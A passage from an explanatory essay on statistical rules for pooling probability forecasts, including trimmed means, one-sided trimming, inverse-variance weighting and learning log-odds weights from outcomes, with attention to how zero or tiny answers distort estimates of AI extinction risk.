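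*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2024) compared more rules, including the highest-density trimmed mean. This rule finds the shortest interval containing a chosen share of the forecasts and averages the forecasts inside it. If most forecasts form a tight cluster, the rule keeps the cluster and drops the forecasts outside it, even if they are all on one side.

One dataset contains forecasts of 462 geopolitical events from the Good Judgment Project, with about 500 forecasters per event. The other contains judgments by about 100 people on whether each of 500 general-knowledge statements was true. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

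| Rule | Geopolitical events | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Symmetrically trimmed mean | 0.084 | 0.171 |
| Highest-density trimmed mean | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| Mean of the five best forecasters | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Skew-adjusted extremized mean | 0.046 | 0.098 |

The symmetrical trim kept only the middle fifth of the forecasts. Powell and colleagues chose that share, and the shares for the highest-density rule, because they gave roughly the best results on these data. Even with that advantage, neither trimmed mean beat the log-odds pool on the geopolitical events. The log-odds pool was partly protected from extreme forecasts because the researchers first moved every forecast slightly towards 50%, which turned a zero into 0.05%. They trimmed probabilities, not log-odds, so the comparison doesn't show whether trimming would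 have improved the log-odds pool.

The best rule in the table gave extra weight to dissenting minorities. If the forecasts have a longer tail on one side than their average and spread would suggest, the rule moves the pooled estimate in that direction, provided that past minorities were right more often than the majority, as they were in both data sets. On many of the questions where this adjustment mattered most, a cluster of forecasts was close to the actual outcome while the majority was spread out elsewhere. Powell and colleagues suspect that the decisive information is often a single fact that few people know.

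That is evidence against automatically discarding a low minority, though it doesn't show that people who answer zero about AI extinction know such a fact. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that they found only an association. As a rule of thumb, the adjustment also requires at least 30 past events with 30 forecasts each to estimate whether minorities should get more weight or less, and there are no such events for extinction.

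None of the headline results in these three studies is for events with a chance below 1%. About a fifth of the geopolitical events happened, and half of the general-knowledge statements were true. An aggregation rule could therefore handle estimates of one in ten thousand and one in a million very badly and still rank first.

The highest-density rule also depends heavily on the scale. If it keeps half the answers on the panel with one zero, the five closest together in percentage points are 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 5%, with an average of 2.62%. The five closest together in log-odds are 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%, with a pool of 8.84%. Small answers are close together in percentage points but far apart in log-odds, so the rule discards the worried respondents when it uses percentage points and the sceptics when it uses log-odds.

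### Trimming one side only

The aggutils package includes this rule as well as an ordinary symmetrical trim and a one-sided trim called "soften_mean", which moves the mean closer to 50%. If the ordinary mean is below 50%, soften_mean discards the lowest answers, a tenth of them by default, and if the mean is above 50%, it discards the highest. Hickman and Jacobs note that soften_mean goes against the usual advice to make a group's forecast more extreme, but say it performs well when some forecasters are overconfident.

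On the panel with one zero, soften_mean raises the linear pool from 8.31% to 9.23%. Doing the same before averaging log-odds would raise the result from zero to 4.31%, the figure for the nine positive answers. If the panel had a second zero, the result would still be zero. In most surveys on AI extinction the mean is well below 50%, so the function can't lower the estimate. Using it amounts to assuming that very low answers are more often overconfident than very high ones. That may be true, but it needs evidence from outside the panel.

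Some supporters of the geometric mean of odds recommend excluding poorly calibrated outliers where possible, and otherwise switching to a rule that resists outliers, such as the median. Identifying poorly calibrated forecasters requires a record of their other forecasts, because being far from everyone else doesn't show that a person is poorly calibrated. The astronomer with the tracking data, for example, was an outlier but was not poorly calibrated.

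Forecasters' track records can justify leaving some of them out. Winkler and Lichtendahl (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, took the nine statistical methods behind the best combined forecast in a forecasting competition and removed those with low accuracy or highly correlated errors. A simple, robust combination of the rest did almost as well as all nine. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022) points out, though, that a forecaster who does poorly alone can still improve a group by contributing different information, and proposes a trimming method that balances accuracy against diversity.

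### Weighting people by reliability

An analyst can give a respondent partial weight instead of counting them fully or leaving them out. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) lists uses for measures of forecasting skill, including selecting a smaller crowd and weighting each person's forecast.

Suppose each person's reported log-odds equal the value the evidence justifies plus a random error. If the errors are independent and average zero, the most precise weighted average gives each person a weight proportional to one over the variance of their errors:

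wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₙ²)

Here σᵢ is the typical size of person i's error in log-odds. A σ of 1 means the person's odds are typically off by a factor of about 2.7, and a σ of 4 means a factor of about 55.

Suppose three people answer 10%, 1% and one in a million, and test questions about rare events with known probabilities show that σ is 1 for the first two people and 4 for the third. The third person then gets a sixteenth of the weight that each of the others gets.

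| Treatment of the third person | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Equal weight | 0.10% |
| Weight based on test questions | 2.4% |
| Left out | 3.2% |

The third answer still lowers the result by about a quarter. If the tests had shown that this person was the most reliable of the three, the same formula would have moved the pooled estimate closer to one in a million. An answer of exactly zero makes the pooled estimate zero at any positive weight, because its log odds are minus infinity and remain so when multiplied by the weight.

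### Why the weight should not depend on the answer

Inverse-variance weighting biases the pool upwards if, for lack of test questions, an answer's reliability is judged by its size. If everyone's error is about the same number of percentage points, the error in log-odds is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is huge for small p. An answer of p then gets a weight proportional to [p(1 − p)]², so tiny answers count for very little.

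Suppose the evidence justifies 1%, and two equally skilled people make errors of equal size in opposite directions. One reports three times the justified odds, a probability of 2.94%, and the other reports a third of them, 0.34%. With equal weights their errors cancel, and the log-odds pool is 1%. The formula gives the higher answer 73 times the weight of the lower one, so the pool becomes 2.86%. Asking more people like these two wouldn't help, because the formula would still give more weight to those who erred upwards.

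For any weight w and error e, the average of their product is

E[we] = E[w] × E[e] + Cov(w, e)

The first term on the right is zero if errors average zero. The covariance is positive when people who err upwards get more weight, which raises the pool. When the weights come from separate test questions, the covariance is zero as long as a person's test score is unrelated to the direction of their error on the question of interest. If the two people got weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from the test, the pool would be 1.9% when the larger weight went to the higher answer and 0.5% when it went to the lower. Averaging these two results in log-odds gives 1%.

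Trimming also weights people by their answers, since it gives the most extreme answers a weight of zero. The errors it introduces cancel if high and low errors are equally common and equally large. They don't cancel if careless people mostly write zero, in which case removing the zeros corrects a bias, or if the best-informed people give the lowest answers, in which case trimming creates one.

The weights should also be fixed first because, as Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) point out in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, someone who sees the forecasts before choosing the weights can produce almost any result. If two experts say 90% and 50%, a weight of about 39% on the first makes the log-odds pool equal to 70%, which is their equally weighted linear pool. The analyst would then be using a different averaging rule but calling it a log-odds pool.

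### Learning weights from outcomes

Neyman and Roughgarden study how to learn the weights for a log-odds pool from a series of questions. For each question, an algorithm sets the weights before the experts give their forecasts. Once the outcome is known, it scores the pooled forecast with the log score and adjusts the weights for the next question. Over the whole series, the aim is to do nearly as well as the best fixed set of weights chosen in hindsight.

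A single tiny answer can make this impossible. Suppose two experts start with equal weights and face 20 questions. On the first, one expert gives an event a probability of e^−20, about 1 in 500 million, and the other gives it 50%. The event happens. The log-odds pool gave it a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so the pool's log loss is 10 nats, compared with 0.69 for the second expert. The second expert then forecasts the other 19 questions perfectly. Even if the algorithm does the same, it never makes up the 9.3 nats it lost on the first question. A longer series doesn't help, because the first expert's first forecast could be smaller still. With 1,000 questions and a first forecast of e^−1000, the pool would lose 500 nats on the first question, which averages half a nat per question over the whole series.

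Neyman and Roughgarden exclude this case by assuming that every expert is calibrated. When a calibrated expert gives a probability of e^−20, the event happens only about once in 500 million times, so the expected loss from the disaster is about 0.00000002 nats. Under this assumption, their algorithm's total shortfall against the best fixed weights grows no faster than √T log T over T questions, so the average shortfall per question shrinks towards zero.

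The result holds even if the experts are imperfectly calibrated, as long as no expert ever understates the chance of an outcome by more than some constant factor. That factor might be 3 or 100, but the same one must apply to every question. A person who writes 0% for something that can happen has understated its chance by an infinite factor, so one rounded zero violates even this weaker assumption. The algorithm also can't verify that the assumption holds, because checking forecasts of one in a million would take millions of outcomes.

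*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) describes an algorithm that learns how to combine experts' forecasts from a long sequence of them, without using the outcomes. It estimates which forecasts the experts tend to give together and chooses the combination that does best in the worst case consistent with calibration. Over time, it does as well as if it had known this pattern from the start. The method assumes that the experts are calibrated, which is in doubt for forecasts of AI extinction.

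In practice, the weights would have to come from forecasters' performance on other questions with known answers. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that such performance may not carry over to the problem of interest, and that collecting data on similar problems may be impractical. In the XPT, accuracy on the first 38 short-run questions was almost unrelated to people's views on long-run risk, so weights based on that accuracy would probably change the pooled estimate of AI extinction very little. Tests on rare events with known probabilities might help more, because they measure whether a person can tell one in ten thousand from one in a million, but they would not show whether that person understands AI.
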